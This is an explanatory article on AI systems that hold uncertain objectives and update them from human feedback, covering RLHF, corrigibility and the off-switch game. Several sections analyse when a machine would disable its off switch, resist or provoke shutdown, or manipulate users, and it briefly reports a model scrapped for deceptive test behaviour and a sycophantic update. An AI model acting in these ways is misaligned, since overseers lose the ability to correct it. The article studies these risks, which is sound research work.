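# AI systems that stay uncertain about their objective and keep revising it from human feedback

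## What it means to treat an objective as provisional

Most AI systems that choose between actions use an objective, also called a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes or answers. The system tries to make the score high. Usually a designer writes the rule, or fits it to data once, and the system then treats it as fixed. A smaller family of systems treats the objective as uncertain. Such a system holds a probability distribution over possible objectives (its objective uncertainty), acts on the current distribution, and updates it as people act, correct the system, compare its answers or complain.

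Designers treat an objective as provisional because people are bad at writing objectives down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write a rule that scores the result from the robot's sensor data. Researchers agree far more about this difficulty than about how uncertainty helps with it. Some argue that a machine unsure of its objective has a reason to let people overrule it. Others value measuring a model's uncertainty because it shows where the model needs more feedback. Critics of the first position hold that uncertainty does not by itself make a machine ready to accept correction, and that designers have to build in that readiness separately.

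### Two ways to book a flight

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant recommends flights. The customer can take a two-stop flight of 10 hours 15 minutes for $100, a one-stop flight of 7 hours 13 minutes for $370, or a nonstop flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for $750. An assistant with the fixed objective "find the lowest price" recommends the $100 flight. If the customer books the nonstop flight instead, the assistant still recommends the cheapest flight next time, because nothing in its design uses the customer's choice to revise the objective. Language models without special training often do assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

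A provisional assistant starts with at least two candidate objectives. Suppose that they score the flights as follows (the scores are invented for illustration):

| Flight | Score if price matters most | Score if time matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap ($100, 10 h 15 min) | 3 | 0 |
| Middle ($370, 7 h 13 min) | 2 | 2 |
| Fast ($750, 4 h 24 min) | 0 | 3 |

The assistant starts with a prior, which gives the price objective a probability of 40% and the time objective 60%. To learn from the customer's choices, it also needs a model of how people choose. In the usual model, the customer is noisily rational, which means they are more likely to choose better options than worse ones and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × score), where a higher β means a more reliable chooser. With β = 1, a customer who cares about price takes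 the cheap flight about 71% of the time, the middle one 26% and the fast one 3.5%. For a customer who cares about time, the figures for the cheap and fast flights are swapped.

Now the customer books the cheap flight. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that its objective gave to this choice, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

- price: 0.40 × 0.705 = 0.282
- time: 0.60 × 0.035 = 0.021
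- new probability of the price objective: 0.282 / (0.282 + 0.021) = 0.93

The posterior is 93% for price and 7% for time, and it becomes the prior for the next trip. If the customer then books the fast flight, the same calculation returns the probability of the price objective to exactly 40%. If the customer had booked the middle flight at the start, the probabilities would not have changed, because that choice is equally likely under both objectives.

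How much one choice changes the assistant's beliefs depends on β, which represents how reliably the assistant assumes the customer chooses. With β = 0.5, the first booking would have raised the probability of the price objective to only 75%, while β = 2 would have raised it to 99.6%. If the assistant assumed a customer who never errs, one cheap booking would reduce the probability of the time objective to zero, and no later booking could raise it again.

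Qiu and colleagues ran the full-size version of this exercise, adapting a task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin and colleagues, 2022). Each of 624 simulated customers had a strong preference, a weak preference or no preference for high or low values of each of four flight features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A program that began by giving all 624 preference sets equal probability and updated by Bayes' rule picked the customer's preferred flight in 58% of new cases after one round and 81% after five. Even exact updating left about one recommendation in five wrong, because five choices are not enough to determine all four preferences. Human participants in the assistant's role went from 39% to 47%. The best of eight language models from 2024 and 2025 reached 58%, and several small ones did not improve. Training helped, and training on the Bayesian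 program's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. The small model Gemma 2 9B reached 76% with the guesses and 61% with the correct answers.

The program holds its probabilities as an explicit list. It is harder to tell whether a neural network holds anything comparable. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in the trained versions of Gemma. An approximation of the correct posterior could be decoded from activity in the middle layers, and it was closer in the model trained on Bayesian guesses than in the model trained on correct answers. But a better decoded posterior was not associated with choices closer to the ideal. The phrase "holding a probability over objectives" therefore describes a language model more loosely than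 it describes the program, and a model can carry information about a person that it does not fully use in its recommendations.

### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

The flight example is a small case of inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

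Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) illustrates this with an agent that keeps steering towards one location, from which it moves on at random to one of three places. The reward might lie at any of the three, and watching the agent for longer does not reveal which. The paper therefore computes a posterior over reward functions instead of choosing one. It uses the same exponential model of choice as above, but replaces an option's immediate score with the total reward the person can expect after taking an action and acting well from then on. It also assumes that the person is pursuing reward, not exploring, and that their way of acting stays the same over time. A customer who tries an airline out of curiosity breaks the first assumption.

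Behaviour is not always available as evidence, since people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, and asked which clip was better. They then trained a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge an output, to account for the answers. The link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry formula:

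P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that people prefer A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the gaps matter. The formula is the noisily rational model again, with two options and β = 1. Raters sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that an answer is random.

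Training a system to score well on such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Plain RLHF finds the one set of scores that best fits the comparisons, and the system then pursues those scores as if they were correct, without keeping a distribution over possible objectives. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation to uncertainty, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

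### When the revision happens

An objective can be provisional on quite different time scales, and the word "update" covers all of them.

The fastest revision happens within one task. Much of this work uses the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share one objective that only the person knows at the start. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot starts with probabilities over the person's possible goals and updates them by inference after each action the person takes. The software assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also infers the user's intent during the task. It represents the possible intents as sentences in ordinary language, and it can ask the user questions as well as act.

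Developers revise the network itself between training rounds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) gathered comparisons of their newest model's answers and added them to the older data. They trained new reward models on the combined data, then used those reward models to train new assistants. They expected the new data to help most with scoring very good answers, because the earlier reward models had been trained on few of them.

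After release, the feedback comes from users instead of paid raters. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an April 2025 update of ChatGPT, and later judged that the signal may have helped make the model sycophantic. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on live sessions and produces a new version every five hours. Cursor says it uses live sessions because simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person who uses it.

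The two systems differ in how quickly their objectives are revised, and also in whether the system itself is uncertain. The robot in an assistance game is uncertain about its objective and can take that into account when choosing what to do. A model that developers retrain every few hours may have no such uncertainty, so between updates it may act as though the objective were final, even though its developers consider it provisional.

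### Kinds of doubt, and readiness for correction

Doubt about an objective can come from too little data or from variation in the data itself. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for these, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty reflects what a model does not know, such as the assistant's 40–60 split before the first booking, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data is collected. If two colleagues share a travel account and one cares about price and the other about time, even a thousand bookings will not reveal a single objective for the account. Asking another question is a sensible response to epistemic uncertainty, but it is much less useful when raters actually disagree.

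Stated probabilities are useful only if they are about right. A system is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its claims are true, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% are true. But calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. If 40% of all customers care most about price, an assistant that gives every customer a 40% probability is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing that distinguishes one customer from another. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem in language models, where methods whose confidence matches average accuracy often do poorly at separating right from wrong answers to a single question.

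A system that lets people change it is called corrigible. Neither good calibration nor a sound posterior guarantees this property. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) give four conditions for it: the agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off; does not manipulate or deceive its programmers; tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them; and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Corrigibility is broader than deference, which means leaving a decision to a person when the system could act alone.

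To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues reduced it to an agent with a shutdown button and listed five desiderata for the agent's objective:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to bring about the pressing in some other way.
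4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, the agent pursues its normal objective.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) restates the list as the standard to meet. The list's second and third items are hard to satisfy together. Suppose the designer gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses the button. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by provoking them into pressing it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose.

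Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about the objective would be enough. They imagined an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction and is uncertain only about what produces it. Its designers framed that question badly, so the agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### When uncertainty changes nothing

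An assistant that is uncertain about its objective but has no chance to learn more acts just like one with a single fixed objective. Suppose the earlier assistant, with probabilities of 40% and 60%, must book one flight now, with no chance to ask and no later trip. Weighting the scores by the probabilities gives the cheap flight 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, the fast flight 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the middle flight 2, so the assistant books the middle flight. An assistant with no doubt, whose fixed objective gave the flights those same scores, would book it too.

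Ramachandran and Amir proved the general result for tasks of many steps. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards at the states it visits, and the weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on which objective is the true one. If w is the weights and R is the rewards, the average of w · R over all candidate objectives therefore equals w times the average of R. So the policy that does best on average across the candidates is also the best policy for the average candidate. The proof assumes a system that maximises expected reward; one that guarded against the worst case could behave differently. The proof also requires the candidates to be scored on a common scale. If every score under the time objective were multiplied by ten, the assistant would book the fast flight, even though neither objective's ranking of the flights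 had changed.

The equivalence no longer holds when the assistant can get evidence before deciding. If it can ask, and the customer answers truthfully, it books the right flight in either case and scores 3 instead of 2. It should therefore ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than one point. Watching one noisy booking first, with β = 1, adds about 0.64 points. An assistant certain of the averaged objective would gain nothing from asking or watching, because it would have no uncertainty to resolve.

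New evidence must also be able to change the assistant's choice. After two cheap bookings in a row, the assistant assigns a 99.6% probability to the price objective. A fast booking would lower that to 93%, but the cheap flight would still be the best recommendation. The assistant is still uncertain, but it has no reason to seek one more observation of that kind.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) bases its case for uncertain machines on the idea that a person's decision to switch a robot off is evidence about the objective, and that it arrives in time to affect what the robot does. Critics use the same reasoning to raise an objection known as fully updated deference. Once a system has learned all it can about its objective, it is in the same position as one that cannot ask, and its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to wait for a person.

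## The case that uncertainty about the objective gives a reason to defer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued that machines should be uncertain about their objectives. He thinks that machines with fixed objectives become harder to correct as they become more capable. He also thinks that a machine that is unsure what people want, and treats their behaviour as evidence about it, would have its own reason to let them intervene. Russell and three colleagues developed a small mathematical model, the off-switch game, that can be used to calculate when a machine has this reason and how strong the reason is.

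### Russell's criticism of fixed objectives

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People supply an objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell points out in *If We Succeed* (2022) that control theory, operations research, statistics and economics also work this way. The approach suits chess, where the rules supply a complete and correct objective. Outside such artificial settings, Russell sees very little chance that anyone will write down an objective completely and correctly.

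Russell argues that people can't rely on watching the machine and repairing its objective when something goes wrong, because a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent the repair. Most objectives are easier to achieve with more resources and fewer interruptions, so the machine gains by acquiring resources and blocking interference, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume that the machine is conscious or has any goals beyond the ones people gave it.

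Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* applies this to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. An algorithm that maximises clicks can raise its score by finding content that people like. It can also raise its score by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict, which nobody asked for. Russell writes that these algorithms do learn to manipulate people, but the source he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote. The example illustrates how this manipulation can happen better than it shows how often it does.

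Russell traces the mistake to a definition of intelligence as acting to achieve one's own objectives, which is reasonable for people but which researchers also applied to machines. People have a right to pursue their own objectives, but machines should pursue ours, and we cannot fully state them. In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and began to use probabilities for both, but they mostly kept assuming that it knows the objective. Russell finds this hard to explain, because many of the problems they worked on had no precise objective. The right medical treatment, for instance, depends on what patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, which the machine does not know at the start.

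Russell returned to the subject in an interview in October 2026, soon after OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* covered that episode. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, Russell now regrets the term "value alignment", which he first used in 2014. People take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run.

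### Three principles

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles in place of the standard model. They are guidance for developers, not rules to write into a machine's code:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

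"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine should give at least a small probability to every logically possible preference, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. "What people do" includes any choice between options, such as reaching for an off switch.

The reason to defer depends on all three principles. A machine that learned what people want but had some other objective could use that knowledge against them. A machine that was already certain of what people want would have nothing to learn from an intervention. And if the machine did not treat human behaviour as evidence, someone pressing the switch would be only an obstacle, like a power cut.

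Russell accepts that uncertainty about the objective makes no difference when the machine can get no further evidence. He therefore attributes the difference between his model and the standard one to the information about preferences that the machine receives while it is running.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the question to one decision. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U but cannot write down the rule that produces it. The machine has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and has three options:

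- **Act.** The machine carries out the action without giving the person a say, for instance by disabling the off switch. The result is worth U.
- **Wait.** The machine proposes the action and lets the person decide. The result is worth U if the person allows the action and 0 if the person switches the machine off.
- **Switch off.** The machine shuts itself down, which is worth 0.

The machine tries to maximise value for the person, so these are its payoffs as well. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Acting then has an expected value of E[U], and waiting has an expected value of E[π(U)U], because the action's value counts only when the person allows it. The incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

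Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the machine does best by leaving the off switch alone and letting the person use it.

The formula shows why it matters that a person controls the switch. Suppose that lightning, rather than a person, might shut the machine down, and that the action goes ahead with the same probability p whatever its value. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. The machine gains from waiting only if it is more likely to be stopped when the action is bad.

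### A person who makes no mistakes

Theorem 1 of the paper covers a person who allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least as high as that of either alternative, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

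If the machine would otherwise have acted, the gain from deferring is the harm that the person prevents, and if it would have switched itself off, the gain is the benefit that the person allows.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth retells Russell's example of an assistant that might book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that the user agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

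Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known version in 1967. Under the theorem's assumptions, someone who maximises expected utility never does worse on average by looking at free information before choosing. The person's decision gives the machine free information about whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know. The machine therefore leaves the switch alone for the same reason a doctor looks at a free test result before choosing a treatment, and it needs no special respect for human authority to do so.

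The off-switch game doesn't reward the machine for shutting down, so it avoids the problem that Soares and colleagues found with such rewards. A machine that expects the person to decide well gains nothing by provoking a shutdown, because it would lose the value of any good action the shutdown prevented. It also has no reason to shut itself down first, since waiting for the person's decision is at least as good.

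### How much human error the machine tolerates

Real people make mistakes, and an example shows how this affects the incentive to defer. Suppose an action is worth +5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 = 4, because the person stops the action whenever it is bad.

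Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 5 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 4 − 6e

This exceeds 2 as long as e is below 1/3. Each mistake either blocks a good action or lets a bad one through. A machine in this position would defer to someone who is wrong 25% of the time, but not to someone who is wrong 40% of the time.

The tolerance falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.98, acting is worth 4.7 and waiting is worth 4.9 − 5.1e, so it waits only while e is below about 0.04. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

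| Probability that the action is good | Best option without asking | Value of waiting for a flawless person | Machine waits while the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (switch off) | 2.5 | 33% |
| 67% | 0 (act or switch off) | 3.3 | 50% |
| 80% | 2 (act) | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 3.5 (act) | 4.5 | 18% |
| 98% | 4.7 (act) | 4.9 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 4.985 (act) | 4.995 | 0.2% |

The machine accepts the most human error when acting and switching off have equal expected value, which in this example means a two-thirds probability that the action is good. It then waits for anyone who is right more than half the time. When the probability is 99.9%, it acts without waiting for a person who is wrong once in 400 decisions. It would still wait for a person who never errs, as Theorem 1 requires, but would gain only 0.01 from waiting.

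### A machine with no doubt at all

At the end of this scale is a machine that is certain that the action is worth some particular value u. Averages are then unnecessary, and the definition of Δ becomes π(u)u − max(u, 0). This gives two cases:

- If u is positive, Δ = π(u)u − u = −u(1 − π(u)).
- If u is negative, Δ = π(u)u.

When the machine is certain of its objective, Δ can't be above zero, whether the action is good or bad. It reaches zero only if the person is sure to allow the good action or sure to stop the bad one. At best, then, the machine has no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it. If the person might make a mistake, the machine does better by deciding alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the same conclusion, but the formula printed beside it has its two cases swapped. Read literally, that formula would make waiting at least as good as acting, however unreliable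 the person is.

A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch, because what the car should do is quite clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. But a machine that is certain of the wrong objective would also calculate that it shouldn't let a competent adult switch it off.

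### Normally distributed beliefs

Theorem 2 measures the trade-off between the machine's doubt and the person's mistakes. It assumes that the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The term π′(U) is the slope of the person's policy, or how much the probability of allowing an action rises when the action gets slightly better. C stands for a correction, in which the person overrules the machine's best guess. If μ is positive, the machine would have acted, so the correction is to switch it off. If μ is negative, the machine would have switched itself off, so the correction is to let it act.

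The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. The left side is the value of waiting. When μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the person switches the machine off. When μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the gain from waiting is the whole right side of the identity, where μE[π(U)] is −|μ| times the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.

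The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is the value the machine would lose if corrections came at random. It grows when the machine strongly favours one option and when the person often overrules it. The first term is what the machine gains because corrections are not random. It is the machine's doubt multiplied by the person's responsiveness to the action's value, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If the average slope is zero or negative, no amount of doubt gives the machine a positive incentive to wait. If μ is zero, even a slightly responsive person is worth waiting for.

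In the paper, the person is noisily rational, as in the flight example, with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). The slope is then βπ(U)(1 − π(U)), which is largest for decisions that the person finds close. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write U/β instead of βU, so a high β in their paper means an unreliable person.)

The belief in the earlier example, +5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6. Suppose the machine instead has a normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation, and the person judges the action's value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 8. This person allows an action worth +5 about 73% of the time and stops one worth −10 about 89% of the time. The average slope is 0.039, so the first term is 36 × 0.039 = 1.41. The person overrules the machine 42% of the time, so the second term is 2 × 0.42 =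 0.84. Δ is the difference, 0.57, which is positive, so the machine waits.

If the machine's standard deviation falls to 3, with the same mean and the same person, the first term drops to 0.41 and the second hardly changes, at 0.81. Δ is then −0.41, so the machine acts without asking. It switches from deferring to acting at a standard deviation of about 4.4. The person is as reliable as before, but their judgement is less useful to the machine. A designer cannot fix this simply by adding uncertainty, because a machine that is more uncertain than its evidence supports does its job worse.

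### Any belief and any pattern of error

Normal distributions are a convenient assumption, but often not a natural one. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped it, along with the formula for noisy choice. They noticed that when a person has only two options, every mistake consists of taking the worse one. A person who errs some of the time therefore behaves like a perfectly rational person who sometimes has exactly the opposite preferences. This allows the machine's decision to depend on just five numbers:

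- P, the probability that the action is good (worth at least 0)
- G, the average value of the action if it is good
- L, the average value of the action if it is bad, which is a negative number
- r₊, the probability that the person decides correctly if the action is good
- r₋, the probability that the person decides correctly if the action is bad

Acting is worth PG + (1 − P)L. For waiting, the proof of their main theorem gives

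P × r₊ × G + (1 − P) × (1 − r₋) × L

The first part is the value of good actions the person allows, and the second is the harm from bad actions the person fails to stop. The printed theorem has r₋ where its proof has 1 − r₋. The printed formula would count harm the person prevents as if it had happened. The proof's version again gives 4 − 6e and a limit of 1/3 for the +5/−10 example.

A single error rate obscures the difference between blocking good actions and missing bad ones. In the same example, let f be the probability that the person blocks a good action and m the probability that the person misses a bad one. Waiting is worth 4(1 − f) − 2m, which is better than acting when 2f + m is less than 1. It is therefore worth waiting for a careless person who never blocks a good action but misses 90% of the bad ones, but not for an overcautious person who stops every bad action and also blocks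 60% of the good ones. More generally, a machine that would otherwise act never loses by waiting for someone who blocks no good actions. Such a machine has a reason to get around its overseer only if it expects the overseer to block good actions. This is a difficulty for safety, because the people in charge of a dangerous system may well want to be overcautious.

Wängberg and colleagues' formula needs a small repair, although they present it as valid for any belief and any pattern of error. Multiplying r₊ by G is correct only if the person is equally likely to allow every good action, whatever its value. Suppose that a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9, and that the person always allows it when it is worth 9 but only half the time when it is worth 1. The formula gives 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 for the good cases, but the true figure is 4.75. A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes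 when more is at stake, so the formula undervalues waiting for such a person. The repair is to replace G with the average value of the good actions that the person allows, and L with the average value of the bad ones that the person allows.

### A machine that learns from comparisons

So far the machine's belief about U has been given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the machine has to learn it from the person's choices. In the running example, the person compares versions of a risotto with different amounts of butter, and the machine updates a probability distribution over curves that describe the person's taste. It then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep the old one or ask.

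Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 comparisons that contained some errors. One machine kept only the curve that best fitted the comparisons. Three others kept a distribution over curves, calculated with different degrees of accuracy. The machine with the single curve never asked, while the other three did and made fairly similar decisions, so even a rough estimate of uncertainty was much better than none.

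The designers programmed these machines to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. The simulations therefore confirm that the algebra still works when the belief comes from data, but they are not evidence of what a trained language model would do. They are relevant to plain RLHF, which also keeps just one set of scores. A system that strictly maximised those scores, and knew that people make mistakes, would have no reason of this kind to wait. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. According to their proof, a machine will defer to a fallible person only if it is uncertain, but an uncertain machine may still act if the person is unreliable enough.

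Benavoli and colleagues also considered a machine that incurs a penalty for asking. If the machine is certain of its objective, it never asks, even if the person is flawless, because it gains nothing from the answer to offset the penalty. An uncertain machine asks only if it expects to gain more than the penalty. In the +5/−10 example with a 0.98 probability of +5, asking a flawless person adds 0.2, so the machine should not ask if the penalty is larger than that. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a machine for asking questions.

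### What the result assumes

The strong version of the result, in which the machine always has a reason to wait, requires several conditions to hold together. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates three of them: the machine's uncertainty is calibrated, the person's interventions are a reasonably good guide to the objective, and the machine has no other source for the same information. Neth adds conditions on how the machine makes decisions.

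The machine has to maximise expected utility. Some other decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a machine that follows one may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Many people are cautious in this way and may want their machines to be too. The machine must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating by Bayes' rule takes too much computation in many realistic problems, and a sophisticated machine would know that its own updating could go wrong. Neth shows that any such doubt makes it rational, in some situations, to refuse free information. He also grants that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so it is unclear how far this mathematics describes them.

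Neth's other objection is that the person's answer may not reflect what they really want. He returns to the hotel example, but now the assistant is fairly confident and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, because of a bad connection, a lie or self-deception, the assistant does better to book without asking. This is the same effect as in the table above, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for it in Theorem 2. Neth shows how small an error rate is enough to refute a claim that the machine will always defer.

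He also shows that deferring differs from receiving free information, because someone who receives information can still choose any option afterwards, while a machine that defers has given up the choice. Suppose the user's answers are misleading 2% of the time. The assistant would lose nothing by hearing the answer, but it would book the hotel whatever the answer was. The theorem about information therefore gives the machine a reason to listen to people, but a reason to obey them only if their answers are reliable enough to change its decision.

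A defender of the off-switch game can reply that a machine should not obey a mistaken person, as with the toddler. Neth accepts this for a machine whose prior beliefs are reasonable. But Russell's argument started from how hard it is to write down the right objective, and the right prior over objectives is presumably just as hard to write down. Any prior that leaves room for both good and bad outcomes leads the machine to wait if the person is flawless, but a badly chosen prior can make it confident enough to go ahead if the person is fallible. This seems to me Neth's most damaging point, because it brings back the problem that uncertainty was supposed to remove.

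In the game, the person also knows all the relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the person and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have a reason to disable the switch even when the person is perfectly rational. The person's decision is also the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The objection of fully updated deference extends this to a machine that has learned all it can about U.

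Finally, the game consists of a single decision, and asking changes only what the machine knows. In practice, a proposal can also change what a person wants, and Neth mentions the worry that an assistant could gain by making its user's preferences easier to satisfy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left sequences of decisions, and errors in the machine's model of the person, to later work.

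## How an assistant infers a person's goal while it works

Unlike the off-switch game, real assistance goes on for many steps, and almost everything a person does along the way is evidence about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled this longer interaction in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and their model is now usually called the assistance game. For years researchers could solve only very small versions of it. In 2025 a group at Berkeley trained an assistant for a version with more than 10^400 possible goals.

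### The rules of the game

An assistance game has two players, a person (H) and a robot (R), and the following parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the person and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′ after both have acted in state s
- Θ, the set of possible objectives, of which one, θ, is the person's
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
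- P₀, the probability of each starting state and objective, which both players know
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight

The game starts with a state and an objective θ drawn at random from the distribution P₀. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

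The robot always aims to get the person what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why this matters with an example. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that the person finds coffee rewarding, but if it adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot tries to get the person their coffee.

Because the person and the robot share the same reward, both have a reason to communicate. A better-informed robot is more useful, so the person gains by teaching it and the robot gains by learning. The designer doesn't have to add a bonus for either.

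### Why exact planning is expensive

The robot's belief is its current probability distribution over θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot doesn't need to remember the rest of the history. Their proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator who knows only what both players know, which excludes θ. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. The person then takes the action for the true θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning by a single agent when part of the state is hidden.

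This problem is much easier than the general one of planning for two cooperating players with private information, because the only private information here is θ, while in the general problem each player may have a whole history that the other has not seen. Even so, with three human actions and 20 possible objectives, the coordinator has 3^20 rules to choose from at each step, or about 3.5 billion. A belief can also take infinitely many values, and each human action leads to a different next belief, so the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. The proof also assumes that the two players can agree on a complete plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

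Designers therefore usually fix a model of the person that gives the probability of each human action for each θ. The robot then plans only its own actions. It no longer has to consider the billions of rules, but it still has to account for the beliefs, and the accuracy of the model now limits how well it can help.

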